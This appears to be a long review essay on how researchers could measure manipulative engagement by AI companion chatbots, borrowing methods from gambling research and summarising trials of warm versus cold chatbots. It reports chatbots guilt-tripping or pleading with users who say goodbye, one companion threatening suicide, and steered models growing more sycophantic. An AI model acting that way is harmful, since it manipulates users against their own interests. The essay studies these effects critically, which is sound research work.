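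Similar replies have also been studied in people who use companions by choice. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. When another woman tried to end a relationship with a Character.AI companion, it threatened suicide. The threat frightened her and left her wary of trying another AI relationship.

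These cases involve much higher stakes than a paid chat with Jessie, but we cannot tell from them how common such replies are or how much they change behaviour. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had written about their relationships online, which probably favoured dramatic stories. A user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a mentally ill person in a book, so the threat may have come from the role and not from any plan to retain customers.

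Chat logs can add evidence from many more conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, on average, more than twice as many messages followed an expression of romantic interest, by either the user or the chatbot, as followed other messages. The romance may have prolonged these conversations, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to start a romance. Researchers could also count the messages that follow goodbyes in logs donated by users, comparing pleading replies with plain ones, but they still couldn't be sure whether the pleading caused any difference.

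Testing only goodbyes also misses other parts of an app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined companion apps for dark patterns, designs that steer users against their own interests. It found 100 instances in how the apps presented choices. For example, every app told users that a feature cost money only after they had started to use it.

### How well the experiment meets the standard

The evidence for causation is strong because the researchers assigned replies at random, registered their analysis in advance, and found that every tactic increased every measure. It is still uncertain how much of the increase depends on the manipulative content and how much on the reply leaving the conversation open.

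The evidence on why people stayed is moderate. They did not stay because they expected to enjoy it, and many were polite to a chatbot they were trying to leave, which suggests social pressure. Curiosity is harder to interpret, because participants gained from waiting if Jessie had something worthwhile to say, but the reply was a false promise if it had nothing. The paper does not report what Jessie said next, and raters would have to read those messages to judge this.

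As evidence of harm, the experiment shows that people stayed after saying they intended to leave, and that many said so again after Jessie's reply. The repetition is better evidence than the original farewell, which the software required. Someone who sent "I'm going to head off now" because of a pop-up may have been happy to stay.

There is almost no evidence of harm. Participants lost about a minute, for which they were paid. The researchers did not ask them afterwards whether they regretted staying, or follow them to see whether they slept less, returned to chatbots more often, or learned to ignore such replies. The ratings of the imaginary app measure only what readers thought they would do.

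### A stronger farewell test

The most useful change would be to wait for people to leave of their own accord. Researchers could give participants a companion chatbot for several weeks and have software detect each person's first natural goodbye and randomly choose the chatbot's reply. Later goodbyes are harder to interpret, because someone who has already been asked to stay once may start closing the app without saying goodbye. That is also worth recording, since it would show that people had learned to avoid the pressure. The software also has to consider context, or it will mistake "my sister never said goodbye" for a farewell.

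The experiment needs better comparison groups. Alongside the plain goodbye, one group should receive an equally open but harmless question. Another could receive the "one more thing" immediately: "Before you go, I liked hearing about your garden. Goodbye!" If people stay when the chatbot withholds the remark but leave when it includes it, the withholding keeps them there. Researchers should also control the messages that follow. The original experiment fixed only the first reply, and at least one participant then received several more pleas.

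Participants also need a commitment that competes with the chat. They could sign up for a second task that starts when the chat ends and pays $2. The payment would fall by one cent for every three seconds of delay, with the balance always on the screen. An extra 82 seconds would then cost 27 cents, and someone who stayed for the full ten minutes would lose the whole $2. If people left at once under these conditions, the original effect probably depended on them having nothing better to do. In a study at home, the commitment could be a bedtime that participants choose each morning.

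The next day, researchers can ask all participants whether they left when they wanted to and whether the last part of the conversation was worth the time. Asking only about regret would not compare the groups fairly, because control participants will have little extra time to regret. So researchers could also let participants choose whether the chatbot should answer their next goodbye plainly or try to keep them talking. If most of the people it had kept talking chose the plain answer, that would be good evidence that they did not value being kept.

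Repeated sessions would show whether the effect lasts. "One more thing" may stop working once users learn that the thing is usually trivial, while guilt may work better as they become attached. Researchers should assign each person to one style of farewell for the whole study and measure total use, because a user who stays an extra minute on Monday may be annoyed enough to skip Tuesday. Total use would also capture the effect of replies that let people leave but bring them back later. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a ChatGPT companion that told him to enjoy his day at school, then added that it wanted to hear all about it that night. In the original experiment, a reply like that might not have kept him any longer than the control reply.

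## Measuring absorption and arousal during a session

A farewell test covers only people who decide to leave. Someone who loses track of time may never say goodbye, and a message count would not distinguish them from someone who stayed on purpose. Gambling researchers have the same problem with players who sit at a machine for hours, so they have measured attention and bodily arousal during play, as well as small changes in how people press the button.

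### Dark flow

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described the "machine zone" in *Addiction by Design* (2012), a study of gamblers in Las Vegas. Players in the zone stop noticing anything except the game. Murch and colleagues repeat one of her anecdotes, about a player who did not notice the person at the next machine having a cardiac arrest.

The zone resembles flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity such as climbing or painting. People in flow also lose track of time and stop thinking about themselves. But Csikszentmihalyi's flow depends on a challenge that matches the person's skill, and slot machines require no skill. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) calls the gambling version dark flow, because players lose more and more money as they lose track of time, and some seek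 the state as an escape.

Researchers measure dark flow with five questionnaire items, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", which players rate from 0 to 4 after a session. None of the items mentions harm, so someone who was happily absorbed in rock climbing could also score high. Researchers are justified in calling the state "dark" only if it is linked to gambling problems, and they have to establish that link separately.

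The correlation between dark flow and scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) varies widely between samples. Among the 136 casino players in the 2017 study, it was .57 for dark flow on a 20-line game. *Reward reactivity and dark flow in slot-machine gambling* (Dixon, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of .25 in 129 players, and another experiment, with 110 gamblers, found .20. *Using deliberate mind-wandering to escape negative mood states* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of .12 in 111 gamblers, which was not significant.

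The samples probably explain part of this decline. The number of participants with PGSI scores of 8 or more fell from 39 in the first study to 26, 13 and 9 in the others. A correlation is harder to detect when few participants have serious problems. The three later studies also interrupted play with questions, which may have broken the absorption the researchers wanted to measure.

Dark flow also correlated with depression in the first two studies (.51 and .29). Dixon and colleagues suggest that the game stops some players from dwelling on their troubles. An absorbing chatbot might give a lonely person the same relief, which would help unless the chatbot kept them from something that helped more.

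### Red squares beside the machine

Questionnaires require people to remember a state in which they were paying little attention to themselves. Murch and colleagues therefore added a dual task, a small second task that measures how much attention people have left over from the main activity. They mounted a screen on each side of a real slot machine. Over 30 minutes, 700 white circles and 15 red squares drifted across the screens towards the machine, each visible for 2.5 seconds. Players had to ignore the circles and press a separate button whenever they saw a red square.

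The 42 students who did the task detected 12.9 of the 15 squares on average, and the 30 community players detected 12.4. Among the community players, those with higher PGSI scores detected fewer squares (*r* = −.49). The correlation among the students was −.17 and not significant, perhaps because few of them had gambling problems and most found nearly every square.

The community result agrees with earlier work by Diskin and Hodgins, in which problem gamblers reacted more slowly to lights flashing around a gambling machine. But the players who missed squares did not report feeling more absorbed. The correlation between detection and reported flow was .16 in the community group and .07 among the students, and neither was significant. Players may have been absorbed without realising it. Testing each person's detection during some other activity would have helped rule out a general difficulty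 with attention.

Students who watched for squares while playing gave an average flow rating of 1.88, compared with 3.26 among 19 students who only played. A dual task can therefore weaken the absorption it measures. Adding targets would make the score more precise but disturb the player more.

### Interrupting people's thoughts

A thought probe interrupts people to ask what they were just thinking about. Murch and colleagues gave their community players 20 such probes in a separate session, and players said their minds had wandered on 35% of them. People whose minds wandered more reported less flow, but mind wandering was unrelated to PGSI scores. The probes therefore tracked how absorbed people felt rather than gambling problems, which the squares tracked. Each result comes from about 28 people, so neither is secure.

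The experiment with 110 gamblers in the lobby of an Ontario casino used probes to compare two games. The multiline game had frequent small wins and disguised losses, while the single-line game had long, silent losing runs. Both cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92%. A probe appeared after every 50 spins, six times per game. People who played the multiline game first were thinking about the game at an average of 4.3 of the six probes, compared with 3.3 for those who started with the single-line game. The difference in dark flow was much smaller, with average ratings of 1.42 and 1.32 out of 4. Wins on the single-line game were rarer but larger, so the experiment doesn't show which property of the multiline game held people's attention.

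Kruger and colleagues compared a slot machine with a deliberately dull task, in which gamblers pressed a mouse button 765 times in sync with soft, medium and loud tones. The gamblers enjoyed the slot machine far more, but their average flow ratings were nearly identical, at 1.54 for the tones and 1.52 for the slot machine. The researchers suspect that people had to concentrate hard to hear the tones in a noisy lobby. If so, the flow questions measured concentration regardless of its cause.

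Chatbot studies that use similar questions have the same weakness. The questionnaire in *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of chatbots for mental health support, includes "The time I spent using the chatbot just slipped away." Someone who spent an hour struggling with a confusing reply might agree as readily as someone who enjoyed the conversation.

### Pauses, button force and skin conductance

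Absorption concerns a whole session, but researchers also want to know how people respond to each win or loss. The simplest measure is the post-reinforcement pause, the time between the last reel stopping and the player starting the next spin, which software records. Researchers also hide a sensor under the spin button to record how hard the player presses it.

Measuring skin conductance requires two electrodes on the fingers of one hand, which the player has to keep still. According to *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play*, researchers take the highest value between one and four seconds after the outcome and subtract the value at the start of that period. Electrodes on the chest or arms record the time between heartbeats, which lengthens as the heart slows.

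Skin conductance responds too slowly to separate reactions to individual spins during normal play. Responses typically peak four to six seconds after an event, but the players in Murch and colleagues' study started a new spin every three to four seconds. The responses overlapped, so the researchers had to abandon the analysis. Experimenters can avoid this by forcing players to wait between spins, though the slower game may be less absorbing.

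Researchers can measure pauses and force without slowing the game. In their 2019 study, Dixon and colleagues measured both after almost every spin of a 301-spin session, then calculated how steeply each player's responses rose with the size of the payout. On average, a pause grew by 9.4 milliseconds for every credit gained, so a payout of 100 credits lengthened it by almost a second.

Players who responded more strongly to payouts enjoyed the session slightly more (correlations of .19 for pauses and .24 for force). They did not have more gambling problems, and the pause measure had a weak negative correlation with PGSI scores (−.18). Dark flow, by contrast, correlated with both enjoyment (.63) and gambling problems (.25). The .63 may be inflated because players rated their absorption and enjoyment in the same questionnaire, whereas the pauses and force came from their behaviour.

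A strong reaction to a chatbot's kind words may also be harmless. A researcher who found that some users responded eagerly to warm replies would still need to show that these users had more trouble stopping or more problems in the rest of their lives.

Pauses are also confounded, because larger wins play longer jingles and players may just be waiting for the music to end. Dixon and colleagues trust force more than pauses, although they cite experiments in which pauses still grew with the payout when researchers measured them from the end of the jingle or made all the jingles equally long.

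In the 2017 study, players pressed hardest after payouts of more than 100 credits. Dixon and colleagues excluded 15 people who had pressed the button rapidly and repeatedly without attending to the results. The most extreme player in the full sample pressed it more than 5,000 times in 500 spins. Researchers who pay participants in chat studies should expect some to type nonsense to get through the session, and should set a rule for excluding them before the study begins.

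### Near misses and the meaning of arousal

Bodily responses, such as those to near misses, are hard to interpret. *Psychophysiological arousal signatures of near-misses in slot machine play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2011) tested 65 people, from novices to problem gamblers, on a three-reel simulator. The near misses analysed were spins in which the first two reels stopped on red sevens and the third stopped with a seven just off the line. The simulator waited at least five seconds after each outcome.

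| Outcome | Average skin conductance response (microsiemens) |
|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.868 |
| Win | 0.094 |
| Other loss | 0.078 |

The heart also slowed more after near misses than after wins or other losses. None of these differences depended on whether people had gambling problems.

Near misses caused about nine times as much arousal as wins. If players had mistaken near misses for wins, near misses should have caused no more arousal than wins did, so Dixon and colleagues conclude that near misses are frustrating. They cite a trivia experiment in which people had larger skin conductance responses when told they were wrong than when told they were right. On this account, players continue to play to escape the frustration, though the evidence that near misses prolong play is weak.

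Suspense could also explain much of the result. Three sevens paid 2,500 credits, while ordinary wins paid between 5 and 25. Once two sevens had appeared, the player had about 0.6 seconds to hope for the jackpot before the third reel stopped. Skin conductance responds slowly, so a reaction to the second seven would show up in the period the researchers measured after the third reel stopped. Their heart data support this explanation, because the differences between outcomes began before that reel stopped. Comparing near misses with jackpots would have been fairer, but each participant won only one jackpot.

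The direction of the effect differs in other experiments. In *Gambling and virtual reality*, skin conductance responses were larger after near misses than after other losses, but heart rate slowed regardless of the outcome. *I was that close*, a scratch-card study, reports the opposite for skin conductance, with an average response of 0.15 after near misses and 0.45 after other losses. Pauses in that study were equally short after near misses and other losses. In *Reinforcing Small Wins and Frustrating Near-Misses*, a second scratch-card study, pauses were longer after near misses than after other losses, and similar to pauses after wins.

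A chatbot that hints at a secret and then changes the subject may be the closest thing in a chat to a near miss in gambling. If the user's skin conductance rises, the user could be curious, annoyed or hopeful. Separate ratings of each feeling, like those De Freitas and colleagues collected, would help distinguish them.

Researchers could partly address the ambiguity by adding events they know to be pleasant or unpleasant. During the chat, participants might occasionally receive a surprise bonus of 50 cents or an error message telling them to retype what they wrote. If skin conductance rises equally after both, a rise indicates that something mattered to the person but not whether they liked it. The researchers would then also need to ask participants how pleasant they found a random sample of replies, since asking after every reply would interrupt the chat too often.

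### Physiology during conversations with chatbots

Researchers have begun to record physiology while people talk to chatbots and virtual agents, but no published study seems to have used such recordings to test a companion chatbot for manipulation. The existing studies mainly show that conversation itself can easily change the measurements.

*Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) compares a neutral virtual agent with one designed to show empathy. Skin conductance responses were larger with the empathetic agent, which the researchers attribute to a more joyful and engaging experience. Dixon and colleagues attribute the same kind of change to frustration after near misses. Both interpretations are plausible, but both groups relied on what they knew about the situation, because they could not have inferred the emotion from skin conductance alone.

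A conversation can also lower arousal. In the driving study *When Context Dominates* (2026), people had fewer skin conductance responses while holding a conversation than while doing no additional task. The researchers link the decrease to mental load. A chatbot that demanded careful thought might therefore look calming.

*MEM-STRESS* (2026) reports heart rates for 30 people during everyday use of a stress-management chatbot that drew on data from a wearable device. Their heart rate averaged 76.4 beats per minute during conversations, compared with 80.7 in the hour before and 80.4 in the hour after. The researchers do not attribute the lower rate to the chatbot because they did not adjust for physical activity, and people may have sat down to chat.

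Skin conductance may also miss the social events that matter most with a companion chatbot. *Studying the influence of single social interactions on approach and avoidance behavior* describes two experiments in which people met virtual agents that reacted in a friendly or unfriendly way. The unfriendly reactions changed heart rate and widened pupils, but had no significant effect on skin conductance. Pupil size would therefore suit a study of a chatbot that becomes unfriendly, but it also depends on screen brightness. The near-miss researchers also recorded pupil size, but did not analyse the data because the winning and losing symbols had different colours.

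Speech also complicates these measurements. In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, a virtual doctor's appearance affected people's heart rate variability but had no detectable effect on the emotions they reported. People may have had feelings they were unaware of, but the researchers note that mental load, breathing, posture and speech also affect heart rate variability. Typing avoids some of these problems but creates others. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which recorded heart rate and pupil size while 24 people argued with a chatbot in a virtual reality headset, used speech because typing in a headset is slow and disruptive.

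Electrodes on the foot would leave both hands free for people typing at a desk. Chat is also slow enough for skin conductance, because replies usually arrive much more than four seconds apart. Researchers also need to know when the reader reaches the emotionally moving sentence in a reply, which eye tracking can show. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) combines eye tracking with skin conductance while people read answers from language models, so the two can be used together. A cheaper option is to send that sentence as a separate message.

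### Tones, time estimates and an errand

For a text chat, tones through headphones would work better than red squares beside the screen. People would miss squares just because they were reading, and would miss more of them when the replies were longer. Participants would hear a low tone every few seconds and press a foot pedal whenever they heard a higher one. Before the chat, the researchers should set the volume for each person and measure how quickly they respond with nothing else to do. This would account for general differences in attention and avoid the problem of the noisy casino lobby.

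The researchers should analyse response times as well as missed tones, because the slot players found so many of the squares that their scores did not distinguish them well. They also need to record whether the person was reading, typing or waiting when each tone sounded. If one chatbot writes longer replies than another, its users will spend more of the session reading and may miss more tones even if the conversation bores them. Comparing only the tones that sound during reading removes much of that difference. If the chatbot speaks aloud, a vibration on the wrist can replace the tones.

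Time estimates disturb a session less than tones do. Researchers hide the clocks, let people chat, and then ask how many minutes have passed. The question has to be a surprise, because people who expect it will keep track of time. It therefore works properly only once per person. An underestimate doesn't show that the time was pleasant. In *Time Perception in Virtual Reality* (2025), people spent time in a tranquil garden, a neutral room and a threatening sewer, and they seemed to underestimate the time most in the sewer.

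Testing whether participants remember an errand comes closer to the harm that worries people about slot machines, where players in the zone may forget to collect their children from school. In a mild laboratory version, participants learn that a button elsewhere on the screen will pay them $2 only if they press it between the 20th and 22nd minute. They can click to see a clock at any time, and the software records each click. Afterwards, the researchers ask those who missed the payment whether they forgot or decided to ignore it, since only forgetting suggests absorption.

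The errand produces one yes-or-no result per person, so it needs many participants. If 15% of people forget with one chatbot and 30% with another, a study needs about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should run the errand separately from the tones, because listening for a signal may remind people that they are in an experiment with other things to do.

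### Reply latency and typing

The length of a chatbot's message is likely to affect how long a person takes to answer much more than any reward does, which makes response time an unreliable equivalent of the pause between spins. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 60-word reply takes 15 seconds to read and a 20-word reply takes five. That ten-second difference is more than ten times the extra pause that a 100-credit payout added on the slot machine.

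A study of latency should first hold the replies constant. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* describes an experiment that gave two styles of companion the same number of turns, maximum reply length and typing indicator. A study of latency needs stricter control, because two replies under the same maximum can still differ in length. Researchers should match the replies' word count and reading difficulty, show each reply all at once, and measure each person's reading speed on neutral text.

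People also need time to think about what to write. A slot player responds to every outcome with the same button press, but a chat user may send "lol" after one reply and a paragraph about their father after the next. A long delay could mean that the user is enjoying a compliment, struggling with a painful question or doing something away from the screen. *Eye2Recall* (2025), a study of older adults discussing photographs with an AI system, tracked both gaze and response latency. Gaze data could at least help to identify delays that occur because the user has looked away.

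Researchers could make participants' responses more comparable by splitting each chatbot reply into two short messages and hiding the second until the participant presses a large button with a force sensor underneath. The first message would be either warm or neutral, with the same word count, and researchers would compare how quickly and how hard people press after each kind. This restores the simple, repeated action that makes slot machines easy to study. It also makes the chatbot more like a slot machine, so the design is better suited to studying reactions to warmth than to testing how a real product affects people.

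Measuring typing speed takes no special equipment, but the results are hard to interpret because speed also depends on the person's skill, the device and the words being typed. Autocomplete can make a slow typist look fast. Researchers can turn it off and compare the gaps between letters in common words with the same person's gaps during a neutral conversation. Even with these controls, someone who types faster than usual may be excited, angry or in a hurry to finish.

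### What to compare the chatbot with

Even a perfect measure of absorption would not show whether a chatbot is manipulative, because people also become absorbed in activities that few people would call manipulative, such as reading a good novel or writing code. Software developers interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) describe losing track of time while "in the zone". A study of absorption therefore needs to compare chatbot use with other activities.

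Two recent studies compare chatbots with reading. Lim, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity from Students Learning*, record skin conductance in students learning from language models or selected texts. *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement* uses a chatbot, a reading task and a control group, and its measures include heart rate variability. Both studies concern learning, where absorption is usually welcome. A test of a companion chatbot needs a wider range of activities, such as those below. The percentages are invented.

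| Activity | What it has in common with the tested chatbot | Forgot the errand | Wished the next day they had stopped sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested chatbot, which ends every reply with a question | | 30% | 35% |
| Neutral version of the same chatbot | Everything except the questions | 15% | 12% |
| Transcript of someone else's chat | The words, without taking part | 12% | 15% |
| Good short story | Enjoyable reading | 30% | 10% |
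| Text chat with a friend | A personal exchange | 25% | 12% |
| Copying out a dull text | Reading and typing | 8% | 20% |

In this example, the questions double the share of people who forget the errand, from 15% to 30%. Few people forget it while copying, so reading and typing alone do not cause much forgetting. But people forget just as often with the short story as with the tested chatbot, so the errand alone gives no reason to think the chatbot is worse than a book.

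The next day, few of the story's readers wish they had stopped sooner, while over a third of the people who used the tested chatbot do. Together with the neutral version's lower figures, this would suggest that the questions absorb people in a way they later regret. The researchers should let people choose when to stop each activity, after a minimum time that includes the errand, because regret means little if the researchers decided how long people stayed.

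Participants should be able to choose from several stories, since a dull story would make the chatbot look unusually absorbing by comparison. They should each invite a real friend, because a conversation with a stranger may be awkward. If researchers want to call absorption in a chatbot dark flow, they would also need to show that it is more common in people whose chatbot use causes problems elsewhere in their lives, as the gambling researchers tried to do with the PGSI.

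## Measuring wanting and liking over weeks

Someone who wishes they had stopped chatting sooner may still open the app the next evening. Addiction researchers explain this by distinguishing liking an experience (enjoying it while it lasts) from wanting it (being motivated to seek it out again). The two usually rise and fall together, but if wanting grows while liking stays level or falls, the person may be becoming dependent.

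### Where the distinction comes from

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence for the distinction between wanting and liking. The first evidence came from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as babies do. When researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's reward areas, the rats stopped seeking food or any other reward. They still licked their lips when sugar solution reached their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

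Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes this system more sensitive in vulnerable people, so that reminders of the drug set off strong urges. Their theory does not require enjoyment to fall. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high.

People may also be unaware of what they want. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. The users insisted that both buttons gave a placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more often, so a questionnaire would not have detected their preference.

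### The evidence in gambling

Some evidence that wanting can drive gambling comes from Parkinson's disease drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling. Brain scans also show stronger responses to gambling cues in compulsive gamblers than in other people, and *The specificity of attentional biases by type of gambling* cites growing evidence that these cues hold compulsive gamblers' attention longer. These findings concern wanting and do not show whether compulsive gamblers enjoy gambling less than they want it.

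One review, *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, comes closer to showing a gap between wanting and liking. It reports that people with gambling disorder have stronger dopamine activity when they expect a reward and weaker activity when the outcome arrives. But it also includes conflicting results from drug research, in which some former cocaine users release less dopamine than the theory predicts.

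*The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 749 people about four kinds of substance and ten behaviours, including gambling. Participants imagined themselves about to start an activity they had done too much, then rated how good it would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. People with more severe problems gave higher ratings for willpower but not for pleasure. This fits the theory, but the willpower result is not surprising, because needing willpower to resist gambling is close to the definition of having a problem with it.

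However, problem gamblers may still look forward to the fun of gambling. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of the Relationship between Positive Outcome Expectancies and Gambling*, people who expected more enjoyment from gambling had more severe problems, although their expectations at a given moment did not predict whether they gambled. Some questionnaires also don't fully separate wanting from liking. *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, a trial of warning messages, recorded enjoyment separately from craving, but a third of its craving scale measured whether people expected gambling to be fun.

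Researchers need more than one session to detect a growing gap between wanting and liking. If someone rates their enjoyment of a chatbot at 70 and their desire to return at 50, the two ratings can't be compared directly, because the scales have no common unit. Researchers can only see whether one rises while the other falls. Novelty also inflates enjoyment at first, and according to the theory, wanting builds up through repeated exposure.

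### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues designed their main trial to look for this pattern. They recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Each person talked to one of the five steered versions of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own wellbeing or British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

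Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation. Each Friday they also rated their attachment, including "separation distress", which the researchers measured with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." The table compares the two warm versions (λ above zero) with the two cold ones (λ below zero).

| Rating, 0–100 | Average lead of the warm versions | Change during the month |
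|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2, not significant | No significant change in the lead |
| Sad that the week's chats were over | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Felt understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank because people tired of warmth and, about equally, because they got used to its absence. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. A company that chose between two chatbots based on first impressions would overestimate how much people prefer the warmer one.

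The rise in separation distress is less certain. It averaged 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and the additional rise with warmer versions was only just statistically significant (*p* = .045). Most of the increase came in the final week, when the statement about sadness referred to losing the chatbot for good rather than for a weekend. The higher ratings may therefore show that participants disliked the permanent ending more, not that they had grown more attached.

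As λ increased, the model became more sycophantic as well as warmer. In the researchers' checks, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warm versions probably also flattered people more, and this flattery may account for some of the attachment.

### The dose curve

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Given the calibration study, poor writing at λ = 1 is unlikely to explain the drop.

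The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. But the curve matters for current products because the typical model from 2025 was closer to 0.5 than to any other dose tested. A study that compared only the coldest version with the warmest could underestimate the effect of a moderately warm chatbot.

### Saying goodbye to the chatbot

Kirk and colleagues also wanted evidence that did not depend on ratings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye gave up their own time to do it. At the study's rate of £12 an hour, two minutes of that time was worth 40p.

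About 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 compared with 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. If 44% is the rate after a month, the rate after one session was about 28%. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so longer exposure may not explain the difference.

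Overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but the rate was also raised for the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity about how a chatbot would react to being shut down. The task is a useful supplement to the ratings, but it is an odd measure of wanting more because a person who says goodbye is accepting the end of the relationship.

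The clearest sign of continued wanting was still a rating, in which people estimated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. People who had used the warm versions gave ratings 5.8 points higher than people who had used the cold ones, after adjustment for their answers before the trial. A single session had no significant effect on this rating a month later.

### Who wanted more and liked less?

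Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress had risen or fallen.

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23.0% whose liking fell while their distress rose as showing signs of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, an increase from roughly 21% to 25%. When they compared warm chatbots that discussed personal topics with cold ones that discussed policy, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

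These percentages are not rates of dependence. The classification counts any rise or fall, however small, so someone whose liking fell by two points in a month could qualify. The statistical model also pulls each person's trend towards the group average, and the average for distress rose largely because of the final week. The 23.0% probably includes some people who were only sorry that the study was ending.

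### No benefit to health

People's growing attachment would be easier to defend if they had also become happier or less lonely. Kirk and colleagues gave them standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Compared with cold versions, warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The margins of error rule out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

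Warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed their own wellbeing ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). They did no worse than people who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations took up time people could have spent on something more beneficial. The comparison with the single-session group is again between people in separate trials.

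### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues give the full results, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) adds an analysis of ordinary users. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and could use it for longer if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, non-personal or free choice), which made nine groups.

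People who used the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it. The dependence scale ran from 1 to 5 and included questions about, for example, distress at being separated from the chatbot. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with a dependence score 0.10 points higher, as well as slightly more loneliness and less contact with other people. The changes were clearest in the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most.

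This link is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. Chatting for longer may make people dependent, dependent people may chat for longer, or a bad month may cause both. Phang and colleagues found that people who had less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more (*r* = −.09), so at least some of the differences between heavy and light users existed before the study began.

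Random assignment supports cautious conclusions about the type of chatbot and the topic. Among people with the same amount of use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people used it, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the engaging voice. If the engaging voice draws reluctant people into chatting for six minutes, comparing them with people who typed for six minutes means comparing reluctant users with keen ones, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

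Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. It excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which removed many of the people who least wanted to return. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have been seasonal.

Participants had free access to ChatGPT on a study account, but most did not want to use it much more than the researchers had paid them to. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required five, although the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Emotional language, such as pet names, stayed level or became rarer in most people's conversations, but became more common for a small group. A trial that reports only averages could easily miss this group.

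Researchers could test whether heavy use causes dependence by randomly assigning some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for 30. This would test the effect of time spent chatting, though people may be affected differently when the time is assigned than when they chat that long because they can't resist.

### Effort as a measure of wanting

Neither trial made people give up much to keep talking. Animal researchers make animals work for rewards with a progressive effort task, in which each reward takes more lever presses than the last. *Role of laterodorsal tegmentum projections to nucleus accumbens in reward-related behaviors* defines the breakpoint as the most effort an animal makes before it stops trying.

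The same task works with people. In *The consequences of exercise-induced weight loss on food reinforcement*, participants clicked a mouse to earn snacks in a game that looked like a slot machine. Five points earned a portion of about 60 calories. Each point took four clicks at first, and that number doubled with each portion up to 1,024, so the first portion took 20 clicks and the last would have taken 5,120. Participants could switch at any time to a second computer and work for a different snack, and they stopped when they no longer wanted either.

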